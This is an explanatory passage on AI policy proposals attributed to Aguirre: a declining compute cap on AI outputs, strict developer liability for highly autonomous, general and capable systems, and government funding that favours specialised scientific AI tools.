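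Scale is the easiest of these to measure. Aguirre proposes a cap on the total computation behind any AI output, starting at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Training one AlphaFold 2 model took less than 10²² operations even if its chips ran at full speed, so such systems would fall well below the cap. The cap would need to fall over time, however, as models come to need less computation for the same ability. If that requirement fell 2.5-fold a year, a rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years. A cap on computation also would not restrict small models that are open to misuse.

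Aguirre would therefore add legal liability. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would be liable for any harm the systems caused, even without proof of carelessness. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This would put the burden of proof on the people who know most about the system, but courts and regulators would still need agreed tests for each property. Autonomy, generality and capability are also hard to separate, since Aguirre notes that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others.

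Governments could favour specialised tools without banning anything, by paying for the measurements those tools need. Stanford HAI reports that most AI models for science come from universities and government institutions, which also supply all the datasets in earth science. A funding programme can use a less precise definition of a specialised tool than a ban can, because misclassifying a project may waste a grant, while the same mistake in a ban could block a useful tool or let a dangerous system through.
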